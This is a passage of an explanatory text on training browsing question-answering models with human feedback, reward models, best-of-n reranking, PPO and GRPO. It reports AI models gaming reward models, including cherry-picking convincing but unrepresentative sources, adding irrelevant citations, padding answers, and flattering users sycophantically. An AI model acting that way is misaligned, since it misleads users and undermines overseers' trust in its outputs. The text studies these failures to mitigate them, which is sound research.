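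The researchers trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. Each doubling of the training data raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 0.4. If the trend for data continued, raising accuracy by just over 5 points would take three doublings, to a total of about 128,000 comparisons and 21,000 hours of rating.

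### Two labels and a stricter choice of raters

Menick and colleagues' raters had a simpler task, because each GopherCite answer comes with a single quotation. They marked each answer as plausible or not and as supported or not, then chose the answer they preferred. An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported if the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true.

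An answer can be plausible or supported without being both. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page with the same claim. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the river Aire with a rugby league team, it answered Castleford and quoted a sentence about the town's team. This answer was plausible but not supported, because the quote didn't mention the river.

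If only one of the two answers passed both tests, raters had to prefer it. Otherwise they could choose freely, with some preference for answers that were helpful, fluent and quick to read. They also had to explain each choice in at least seven words. They were instructed not to use a search engine, but they could not count an answer as supported if they happened to know it was false.

Menick and colleagues were stricter than OpenAI about whose judgements they used. They rated 20 comparisons themselves, gave the same 20 to 100 people from a crowdsourcing platform, and kept those who agreed with them at least 85 percent of the time on both labels and on the overall preference. Only 24 passed, but three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who produced all the training data. This should reduce careless mistakes, but it also selects people who share the researchers' views, so high agreement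 within the pool is weak evidence of what other readers would think.

Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on the resulting 33,242 rated pairs, using the same kind of loss as WebGPT. They also trained it to predict whether each answer was both plausible and supported, and gave the two tasks equal weight. The plausibility and support labels thus affected the scores directly, whereas WebGPT's reward model learned about support only through the final rating.

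### Feedback on parts of an answer

One overall preference gives very little information about a long answer. If a rater prefers the second of two five-paragraph answers, the reason could be that the first has a wrong date, a missing point or a rambling introduction, and the reward model has to learn which it was from thousands of other examples.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark the errors instead. Their model was given a question and a set of passages, rather than browsing for them, and wrote an answer of several sentences. Raters highlighted any text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any facts that were wrong or that they couldn't verify from the passages. They also noted whether the answer left out important information. Raters seldom agreed on where an error began and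 ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of the three kinds of error. For comparison, they had the same people give overall preferences and trained an ordinary reward model on those. Marking the errors in one answer took about 6 minutes, the same as comparing four answers.

The ordinary reward model correctly predicted people's preferred answer only 57.2 percent of the time, not far above chance. The model for missing information correctly predicted the more complete of two answers 70.9 percent of the time. Some of that difference is expected because completeness is a narrower question than overall quality, but it also suggests that raters are more predictable when they know what to look for.

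The effect on the finished answers was less clear. People comparing the two models preferred the one trained on marked errors in 30.5 percent of cases and the one trained on overall preferences in 24.5 percent, with ties in the remaining 45 percent. On 200 test questions, that is a lead of about 12 answers, which could easily be chance. The models differed more in the separate error counts. Training on overall preferences had reduced factual errors but made the answers more rambling than before, while training on marked errors reduced factual errors further without making the answers more rambling.

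With separate scores, someone must also decide how much each one counts. When Wu and colleagues removed the score for relevance, the model copied long stretches of the passages into its answers. When they removed the score for facts, it gave short, direct answers that were often invented. Raters who give a single overall preference make the same trade-off themselves, but nobody can see or adjust the weights.

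### Judging the steps as well as the answer

WebGPT's raters compared final answers and their references, not the browsing that produced them. Each judgement therefore applies to a whole episode of up to 100 commands, whether the individual commands were good or bad. Yet Nakano and colleagues found that browsing explained almost as much of the variation in reward model scores as the answering phase did.

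The problem is worse for models that act on websites, where many runs end in failure. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that requires finding a colleague's message and reacting to it with a fire emoji. One model never finds the message, while another finds it and picks the wrong emoji. Both score zero, although the second was one click from success.

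Chung and colleagues built ten websites that automatically record what each action achieves, and tested six models on 1,800 tasks. Three small models completed similar shares of the tasks, between 34 and 37 percent, but one of them, UI-TARS, found the right item 5.9 points more often than another, GUI-Owl, and was 4.7 points less likely to finish the task after finding it. Those gaps are modest, but the gaps between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on one question-and-answer site were larger. Anthropic's model was 30 points more likely to use the navigation a task called for, but 6.7 points less likely to open an item and inspect it. A developer could use these differences to choose what to train next.

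This kind of automatic record is possible only on websites the researchers control. Elsewhere, people have to review the steps, which is slow. For *SeekJudge* (2026), people labelled about 5,000 steps from 278 tasks as correct or incorrect. Only about 500 were errors, so a judge that approved every step would be right about 90 percent of the time without catching any errors. The researchers therefore used F1, a score that combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the judge reports.

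Even judging whether a whole run succeeded is hard. On the same tasks, human experts' verdicts on complete runs had an F1 of 82.2, though the researchers had deliberately kept cases on which their judge models were unsure. For *OSReward* (2026), three annotators independently labelled every run before a further review. The experts who labelled runs for *AgentRewardBench* (2025) also recorded whether the model had caused side effects or got stuck repeating the same actions, which a verdict of success alone would not show.

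The cost of collecting human judgements has led many developers to use language models to judge steps, but this is also difficult. A run in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) can have hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. For each step, the judge must decide which subgoal the model was working towards, whether that subgoal was achievable at that point and whether the step made progress. The researchers sometimes had to send hundreds of screenshots in one request, and succeeded only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

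A cheaper option is to train a smaller reward model to judge individual steps. In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason for this. A developer can let a model write eight answers and keep the best, but some actions, such as booking a non-refundable plane ticket, can't be undone, so they have to be judged before the model takes them.

Kim and colleagues took their training data from people doing tasks on real websites, rather than asking people to compare actions. At each step, they treated the person's action as better than the alternatives that language models proposed. This produced about 40,000 pairs cheaply, but a different action isn't necessarily a worse one. For example, clicking on a search box and typing straight into it may both be fine. They used rules to filter out such cases as far as they could.

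Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task, then scores how far a proposed action advances each one. Its larger version was tested on tasks from WebArena, a collection of self-hosted websites for testing. In 85 percent of those tasks, it ranked the human's action above four alternatives at every step. GPT-4o, which had no special training for this, did so in at most 15 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer general models may well do better.

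Kim and colleagues then used Web-Shepherd to choose among five proposed actions at each step. This raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on 165 tasks from 23.6 to 34.5 percent. But a poor judge can lower the success rate, which fell from 31.5 to 26.7 percent when GPT-4o-mini chose among actions proposed by the stronger GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues did not test Web-Shepherd as a reward for reinforcement learning.

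They also found that training the reward model to write out its reasoning and a verdict worked better here than using the Bradley–Terry loss, particularly on unfamiliar websites. Web-Shepherd still made some typical mistakes, such as giving a low score to scrolling down a page when the next screen contained the information the browsing model needed. The value of a step is often hard for a person or a model to judge until later.

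One approach is to judge the steps afterwards. According to *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), CriticSearch gives a language model the complete episode and the correct answer and has it assess each earlier turn. SmartSearch scores each query for novelty and usefulness. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* proposes drawing the signal from the model being trained instead of using a separate judge of steps.

Developers haven't settled on whether to score individual steps or only the whole run. *OpAgent* (2026) scores steps with fixed rules and uses a model to judge the whole run, while *OpenWebRL* (2026) rewards only the success of the whole run. Judging steps seems most clearly worthwhile when an action can't be undone. It is riskier for research questions, where many routes lead to a good answer, because it may penalize a sensible but unexpected route.

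### What raters miss

Raters who judge whether a claim is supported see only the passages the model selected. If nine studies contradict a claim and one backs it, the model can quote only that one, and a careful rater will correctly mark the claim as supported. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages models to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even when those references don't fairly represent the evidence. They expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable and questions more contentious.

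The WebGPT researchers had little evidence that the model was already cherry-picking sources. They noticed that it usually accepted the assumptions in a question, and tested this with 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. For each topic they wrote a sceptical question, a neutral one and one that took the false belief for granted, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" The last kind tended to get more inaccurate answers, but the sample was too small for firm conclusions. All the models also rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on that. The test is only indirect evidence of cherry-picking, because it measured the accuracy of answers, not whether the model had passed over better sources.

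Menick and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that an answer can be supported by its source and still be false. On a set of questions designed to draw false answers, raters judged 59.3 percent of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2 percent truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true but accepted them under the rules. Having to quote a source also made truthful answers difficult, since few web pages state that an energy drink doesn't make people grow wings.

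Ordinary users check answers less than paid raters do. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. In seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, adding terms for features such as answer length and number of citations. A positive coefficient means answers with more of that feature tended to win.

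Users favoured longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). To test whether the quality of the citations mattered, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

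Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media were also slightly more likely to win, while those that cited Wikipedia were slightly more likely to lose. Wikipedia articles are often too broad for a specific question. In one case, the losing answer cited Wikipedia for sports news, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information.

These are correlations, so answers with many citations may have won for some other reason. The votes weren't random, though. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, excluding ties. The results also don't show that WebGPT's contractors made the same mistake, since their procedure included marking the support for individual claims. But the results are a warning for anyone who trains on quick votes or thumbs-up ratings from users. A reward model trained on these votes would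 probably score an irrelevant citation almost as highly as a sound one, and irrelevant citations are much easier to produce.

### Proposed remedies

Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues both suggest debate, in which one model looks for evidence for a claim and another looks for evidence against it. This would address cherry-picking, because the rater would also see evidence that the first model left out. It could also help with negative claims. No short quotation can prove that no US president was ever an AI researcher, but a rater could accept the claim if an opponent searched hard for a counterexample and failed to find one. Neither team tested debate, and it would presumably make a ten-minute comparison longer. It also depends on the opposing model being able to find the missing evidence.

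A second proposal is assisted rating, in which a model helps the person judge, for instance by breaking a long answer into claims or pointing out doubtful ones. The evidence for this is indirect. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed more when they looked for specific errors than when they gave overall preferences. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a checklist raised GPT-4o-mini's score for judging steps in the WebArena tasks from 34.4 to 60.0, where 100 means always ranking the human's action first. People may respond to checklists differently from a model, though. The checklists could also mislead. Some that Web-Shepherd wrote included looking for a filter on websites that had none, and a human rater might also trust a faulty list.

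Expert raters should help when a layperson can't follow the cited passage, but expertise doesn't remove much of the disagreement on general questions. OpenAI's researchers, who designed the comparison task, agreed with their contractors 74 percent of the time, while the contractors agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from answers that are close in quality, which experts would also find hard to compare. An expert who sees only the passages the model chose can still miss what it left out, unless the expert already knows the subject or has time to search.

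## Optimising answers against the reward model

Nakano and colleagues used their reward model in two ways. They sampled many answers to the same question from the browsing model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They also trained the browsing model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward. The first method is much simpler and worked better.

### Picking the best of many answers

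Researchers call the first method best-of-n, rejection sampling or reranking. The cloned model runs n complete episodes for one question, each with its own searches and quotes. The reward model scores every answer, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The browsing model needs no further training, and the developer can change n at any time.

The drawback is that each answer takes a lot of computation. With 64 attempts and a limit of 100 actions per attempt, a single answer could take 6,400 browser actions. A developer with a fixed amount of computation per question can use it for more attempts or a larger model, and Nakano and colleagues found that a combination of the two was most efficient. They settled on 4 attempts for their 760-million-parameter model, 16 for the 13-billion model and 64 for the 175-billion model. Even 4 attempts made a clear difference to people's preferences,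 according to *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an OpenAI post on the mathematics of the method.

### Training the model with PPO

For reinforcement learning, Nakano and colleagues started from the cloned model and gave it new questions, 90 percent of them from ELI5 and the rest from TriviaQA. The reward for an episode was

total reward = r(q, a) − β Σ log( π(xₜ) / π₀(xₜ) )

where r(q, a) is the reward model's score for answer a to question q. The sum runs over every token xₜ the model wrote during the episode, including its browser commands. π is the probability that the model in training gives to the token, π₀ is the probability that the cloned model gives to it, and β was 0.02.

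The second term is a penalty for moving away from the cloned model. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, writing that token adds log 4, or 1.39, to the sum and lowers the reward by 0.028 points. The sum's average over many episodes is the KL divergence between the two models, in nats. The penalty applies at every token, while the score arrives only at the end of the episode. This is still the usual arrangement, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

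The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model answers a batch of questions, and a second network estimates, at each point in an episode, how much reward is still to come. PPO makes an episode's tokens more likely if the episode turns out better than estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. Once a token's probability has moved by more than 20 percent from its value when the batch was collected, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. This limits how much one lucky batch can change the model.

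Browsing made PPO training slow. Each round ran 256 copies of the browser for 256 steps each and took several hours. To help the model learn more from each browsing episode, Nakano and colleagues had it write 15 extra answers from the same quotes, each scored separately. They tried this because answering takes far fewer steps than browsing but affects the score slightly more. The extra answers roughly halved the number of browsing episodes the model needed.

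The researchers stopped training the largest model after 18 rounds, when it was about 12 nats from the cloned model. They chose this point by having people compare answers from a couple of stopping points. The penalty at 12 nats was only 0.24 points, so stopping early probably did more than the penalty to keep the model close to the cloned one.

### Why best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning

Raters preferred best-of-64 answers to ordinary answers from the same 175-billion-parameter cloned model 68 percent of the time. They preferred the RL model's answers to the cloned model's ordinary answers only 58 percent of the time, a lead of about 0.32 points on the reward model's scale, less than half the lead of best-of-64. Applying best-of-n to the RL model was hardly better than applying it to the cloned model, so Nakano and colleagues left RL out of the systems they evaluated in full.

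"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" gives several possible reasons why best-of-64 outperformed RL. Best-of-64 uses 64 times as much computation per answer, and many attempts at writing may be better than one. The web is also unpredictable, and a promising search result can turn out to be useless. With 64 episodes, the reward model can choose with hindsight among what the searches found, whereas an RL model that browses well still has only one attempt and can be unlucky.

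No experiment in the WebGPT paper separates these two explanations. One test would be to sample 64 answers from a single set of quotes and compare the best of them with the best of 64 complete episodes. If the complete episodes did much better, the extra browsing would be the explanation. Browsing affects the score almost as much as answering does, so choosing between different sets of quotes probably helps a good deal.

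A third explanation is that the reward model may have been easier for RL to exploit because it was trained on few answers of the kind RL produces. Most of the answers that raters compared came from cloned models and best-of-n. Indirect support comes from a second reward model, which Nakano and colleagues trained on separate comparisons to predict what people would prefer. They vouched for its predictions only for answers that had not come from RL.

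RL also has more settings to tune. The paper has some evidence that tuning matters, although it comes from the cloned model. The researchers closed much of the initial gap between the cloned model and the RL model by carefully choosing the cloned model's number of training passes and the amount of randomness in its output. Comparing RL with a poorly tuned cloned model would have made RL look far more useful than it was. Nobody tested how much RL would have gained from more tuning.

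Menick and colleagues ran a similar comparison for GopherCite, using a different RL algorithm but also a KL penalty. The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported. Natural Questions contains mostly short factual questions.

| GopherCite model | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| RL, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
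| RL, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

With one answer per question, RL added about 10 points on both Natural Questions and ELI5. With reranking, the supervised model did better on Natural Questions and the RL model did better on ELI5. These leads amount to only about 6 of 115 questions and 11 of 121, and the margins of error overlap in both cases.

Menick and colleagues suggest that RL made the model's answers more alike, which leaves the reward model less variety to choose from. Nakano and colleagues suspect the same of WebGPT. This alone doesn't explain why GopherCite's RL model stayed ahead on ELI5. Menick and colleagues suggest that it did so because they used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions in the RL training.

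In both projects, reranking helped more than RL did. RL is still useful when a product can generate only one answer per question. A developer can also combine the advantages of both by training a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers, which moves the extra computation from each question to the training stage. Meta did something like this for its Llama 2 models, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024).

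### How far each method moves the model

Best-of-n doesn't change the model's parameters, but it does change which answers users see, so it also has a KL divergence from the cloned model. The usual formula is

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n answers and the model's ordinary answers can be derived by ranking all the answers the model might give by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank u. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which, when n is large, is large near the top and almost zero elsewhere. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers picked, which equals ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

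Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The bound is close when the model is very unlikely to produce the same answer twice. That should be true of WebGPT, since two episodes, each with dozens of commands and a paragraph of prose, will hardly ever match.

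For n = 64 the bound is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. The RL model had moved almost four times as far, yet people liked its answers less. Best-of-n would need about 440,000 attempts per question to reach 12 nats.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that RL needs far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the fourfold difference doesn't mean that RL had optimised the score four times as hard. They advise against using KL to compare the two methods. Some changes increase the divergence without affecting quality. For example, an RL model might come to prefer one of two equally good ways of wording a search. KL is more useful for following a single training run, or for comparing runs that use the same method.

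### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model is an imperfect guide to what people want, so optimising answers for a higher score eventually stops improving them and can make them worse. This is called over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Tracing the effect with human raters would take a huge number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and checked what the large one, which they called the gold model, thought of the results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

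best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how quickly answers improve at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. A larger answering model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise sooner. Gao and colleagues mention seeing similar-looking curves for WebGPT but give no figures.

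Gao and colleagues describe several ways this can happen, and two seem most relevant here. The first is noise. Some answers score too high by luck, and choosing the highest score favours them. Under fairly simple assumptions, noise makes the real improvement smaller than the increase in score, but it doesn't make answers worse. Answers usually get worse only in the second case, when optimisation makes them unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length helps.

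### Estimating the right number of attempts

Nakano and colleagues used two reward models to estimate how good best-of-n answers would be at each n without asking people to rate them all. The training reward model picked the answer, and a validation reward model, trained on separate comparisons, scored it. If an answer had been picked only because of a quirk in the training model, the validation model would often give it a lower score.

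The obvious procedure is to generate n answers, pick one, score it and repeat many times, but this wastes a lot of answers. Nakano and colleagues instead generated N answers once and worked out the average result over every possible group of n. They sorted the answers by training reward, from S₁ (lowest) to S_N (highest). Answer Sᵢ wins a group only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it, and there are C(i−1, n−1) such groups out of C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is therefore

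expected score = Σ [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] × validation score of Sᵢ

where the sum runs from i = n to N.

Suppose the model gives four answers to the crow question. From lowest to highest training reward, their validation scores are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. For n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The fourth answer has the higher training reward in three of them, the third in two, the second in one and the first in none. The expected validation score is (3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5)/6, or about 0.583.

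| n | Share of groups won by each answer, lowest training reward first | Expected validation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.400 |

The training reward of the chosen answer cannot fall as n increases, but the validation score peaks at n = 2, and at n = 4 it is lower than for an answer picked at random. This over-optimisation happens because the training reward model ranks the fourth answer highest, while the validation model ranks it second from last. The fourth answer might, for example, be padded with extra citations that raised its training reward.

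Four answers to one question are weak evidence, and the last row depends on a single answer. In practice, developers average the estimates over many questions and generate more answers than the largest n they care about. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same estimator with 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions.

For WebGPT, the validation model's estimates matched people's preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected the estimates to become too optimistic at much larger n, because the validation model is also flawed. Both reward models were trained on ratings from the same pool of people, so an answer that those people would overrate can get a high score from both.

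### Signs of over-optimisation

The clearest sign of over-optimisation is a reward score that keeps rising after human preferences, or a validation model's scores, have levelled off. A developer who watches only the training reward will miss it. In GopherCite's tests on ELI5, raters found the RL model's answers less plausible as the number of candidates grew, and the best of 16 was better than the best of 64.

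Optimising against the reward model often changes the answers in visible ways. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better. Answers to the same question may also become more alike, so Nakano and colleagues monitored the randomness of the model's output during RL. For a browsing model, it would make sense to track both the number of citations and the share that support their claims, in case the model learns to add irrelevant ones.

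Some changes in a model are hard to notice unless someone measures them. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* gives the example of an OpenAI model that became sycophantic in 2025, flattering and agreeing with users too readily. Expert testers had reported that the model "felt off", but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy.

### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to optimise less, by choosing a smaller n or stopping RL earlier. A KL penalty is also meant to help, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had about the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A low KL divergence doesn't rule out over-optimisation either, because a small change that exploits a particular weakness in the reward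 model can alter a model's behaviour a great deal.

Answers improve only slowly as more comparisons are collected. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on the improvement. It grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the two are about equal, further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best improvement from each closely followed the predicted curve.

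If their rule applied to WebGPT, increasing the number of comparisons from 16,000 to 128,000 would add only ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, to the useful KL budget. Their labels came from a large reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' work, so the rule still needs testing with human labels.

Optimisation makes the model's answers unlike the reward model's old training data, so it may be better to collect new comparisons on the optimised model's answers and then retrain the reward model. Menick and colleagues did this, repeating the whole cycle of rating and training four times for short factual questions and twice more for ELI5.

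Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the approach over four rounds, using small models and a larger reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation decreased each round, but most of the improvement came by the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest comparisons. Restarting the answering model from its original imitation-trained version each round was also safer, because a model that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

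Another remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, in the hope that an answer which fools one won't fool the others. This depends on how similar their errors are. If J models have errors of equal size σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the error variance to 60 percent of a single model's. Adding more models can't reduce it below 50 percent. Afrin and Shihab (2026) measured this for real reward models in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* and found that four were only about as effective as one and a half independent ones.

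They also tested groups of reward models on school maths problems, where a program could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem and the reward models picked one. Averaging the scores of five reward models greatly reduced the inflation in the chosen answers' scores compared with using one, but the share of correct picks rose by only 2.8 percentage points. The five-model average picked a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, although about 37 percent had a correct answer among the 32. More complex ways of combining the scores did no better than a plain average. The language model rarely solved these problems, so the gains could differ for a stronger one.

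Merging several reward models into one saves compute, because only one has to run. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes this method in its review of remedies. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the parameters of the reward models from successive rounds, but pooling the comparisons worked better.

Some newer methods train the answering model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality for them. Correcting for answer length, a common fix, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

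None of these methods reliably catches an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab prove that such an error can't be detected from the models' scores alone, because models that are wrong in the same way agree with each other. Browsing models are especially vulnerable, because reward models trained on the same raters' judgements all tend to favour the kind of cherry-picked quotes those raters accepted. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer or a person who has searched for sources independently.

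## Training search with checkable answers and rubrics

A known correct answer is one example of this kind of outside evidence. When the reward depends on matching that answer, a model can't earn it by supporting a wrong answer with a well-chosen quotation.

The time human ratings take also pushed developers toward checkable answers. Nakano and colleagues' contractors spent about 10 minutes on each comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large model that anyone can download, describes four weeks of RL with more than 100 million attempts at many kinds of tasks. People can't rate even a small share of those attempts, so a developer needs either a reward model, which the browsing model may learn to exploit, or a reward based on checking the answer.

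OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes only briefly how the company trained deep research, its report-writing product. RL on new browsing tasks taught the model to search, click, scroll and interpret files. Some tasks had known answers, while more open-ended ones came with rubrics. A language model graded both kinds, reasoning in writing before giving its verdict. Grading therefore relied on a model's judgement even when the answer was known, but deciding whether an answer matches a key is much easier than deciding whether it is good.

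### What people still do

People now do much of their work before training starts. For example, in *PaperSearchQA* (2026), a project to train models to search biomedical papers, biologists settled on ten categories of question that working scientists might ask, such as which gene causes a hereditary disease. A language model then wrote questions and answers from the abstracts of published papers. The biologists commented on batches of 200, and a colleague revised the model's instructions in response. This produced about 60,000 questions for roughly $600 in model fees, not counting the biologists' time.

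The answer key must be prepared carefully, because a wrong entry penalises the model for a correct answer. A gene can have several names, so the researchers had a language model list synonyms and accepted any of them. Another paper might name a different gene for the same disease, which is harder to rule out, but the biologists found few such cases.

People also write rubrics and check graders. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared their grader's verdicts with their own on 10 episodes, and the two matched on 95.1 percent of 164 rubric items. This agreement is reassuring, but the episodes came from a model that had not yet trained against the grader, so they contained few attempts to exploit it.

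### Search-R1

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first open recipes for training search this way. It started from small Qwen2.5 models and gave them no demonstrations of searching, only a short instruction to reason first and then either search or answer.

When the model writes a query between two special markers, the software pauses the model, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and appends the three best passages. The model then reasons about them and can search again. The episode ends when the model writes an answer between another pair of markers or reaches the limit on actions. If it writes neither a valid query nor an answer, the software adds a sentence telling it that the action was wrong and that it should rethink.

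The reward is 1 if the model's answer exactly matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The model gets no separate reward for good search queries. Jin and colleagues chose not to train a reward model because large-scale RL is sensitive to the exact form of the reward and retraining a reward model takes extra compute.

The researchers left the retrieved text out of the loss, as some developers do in imitation training, and also out of the KL penalty. Otherwise RL would also train the model to reproduce whatever passages came before a correct answer. Across seven collections of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1 percent with the retrieved text left out of the loss and 34.3 percent with it included.

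| Method, 7-billion-parameter model | Average of seven collections | MuSiQue, the hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 18.1% | 3.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.7% | 6.6% |
| RL without search | 27.6% | 8.3% |
| Retrieve once, then answer | 30.4% | 5.8% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 19.6% |

The training questions came from only two of the seven collections, so the model had learned something about searching that carried over to the others. It also searched more often as training went on, although it was not directly rewarded for searching. The gain was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose best version averaged 33.6 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for retrieving once. In *PaperSearchQA*, the same method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on questions about biomedical abstracts to 51.0 percent, from 36.5 percent with a single retrieval.

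### Learning from a group of attempts

Search-R1's main results come from PPO, which needs a second network to estimate the reward still to come. Many later projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which instead compares several attempts at the same question. Attempt i receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and training makes the tokens of that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

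Suppose four attempts at a question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first attempt succeeds, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success has more influence. If all four succeed or all four fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

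The difficulty of the questions therefore determines how much computation is wasted. With eight attempts per question, a model that succeeds half the time will produce a group with both successes and failures 99 percent of the time. For a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, only about 8 percent of groups will be mixed, and the computation spent on the others is wasted.

GRPO doesn't need the second network, but it can be unstable. Jin and colleagues saw its reward collapse after many steps, and in *PaperSearchQA* the reward fell to zero in some runs. Final scores don't clearly favour either algorithm. PPO scored higher when training started from the plain 7-billion-parameter model (43.1 against 35.0 percent), while GRPO scored slightly higher when it started from the version already trained to follow instructions (39.6 against 38.5 percent).

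### Making questions hard enough

As a model improves, it answers more questions correctly on every attempt in a group, so developers need harder questions with answers that are still easy to check. They usually create these by linking several facts and obscuring the details that would make them easy to find.

For example, "Where was Henry Moore born?" takes one search, and the answer is Castleford. The question is harder if it describes Moore only as the sculptor whose bronze stands where physicists first achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The answer is still one word, but the model now has to find the site, then the bronze and its sculptor, before it can look up the birthplace.

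Reflection generated some of Beam's questions by working backwards from the answer. Starting from a Wikipedia article about the answer, one model planned the question while another browsed for linked facts. The two models added links and conditions until only one answer fitted. Other questions came from commercial suppliers and open collections, including Du and colleagues' OpenSeeker.

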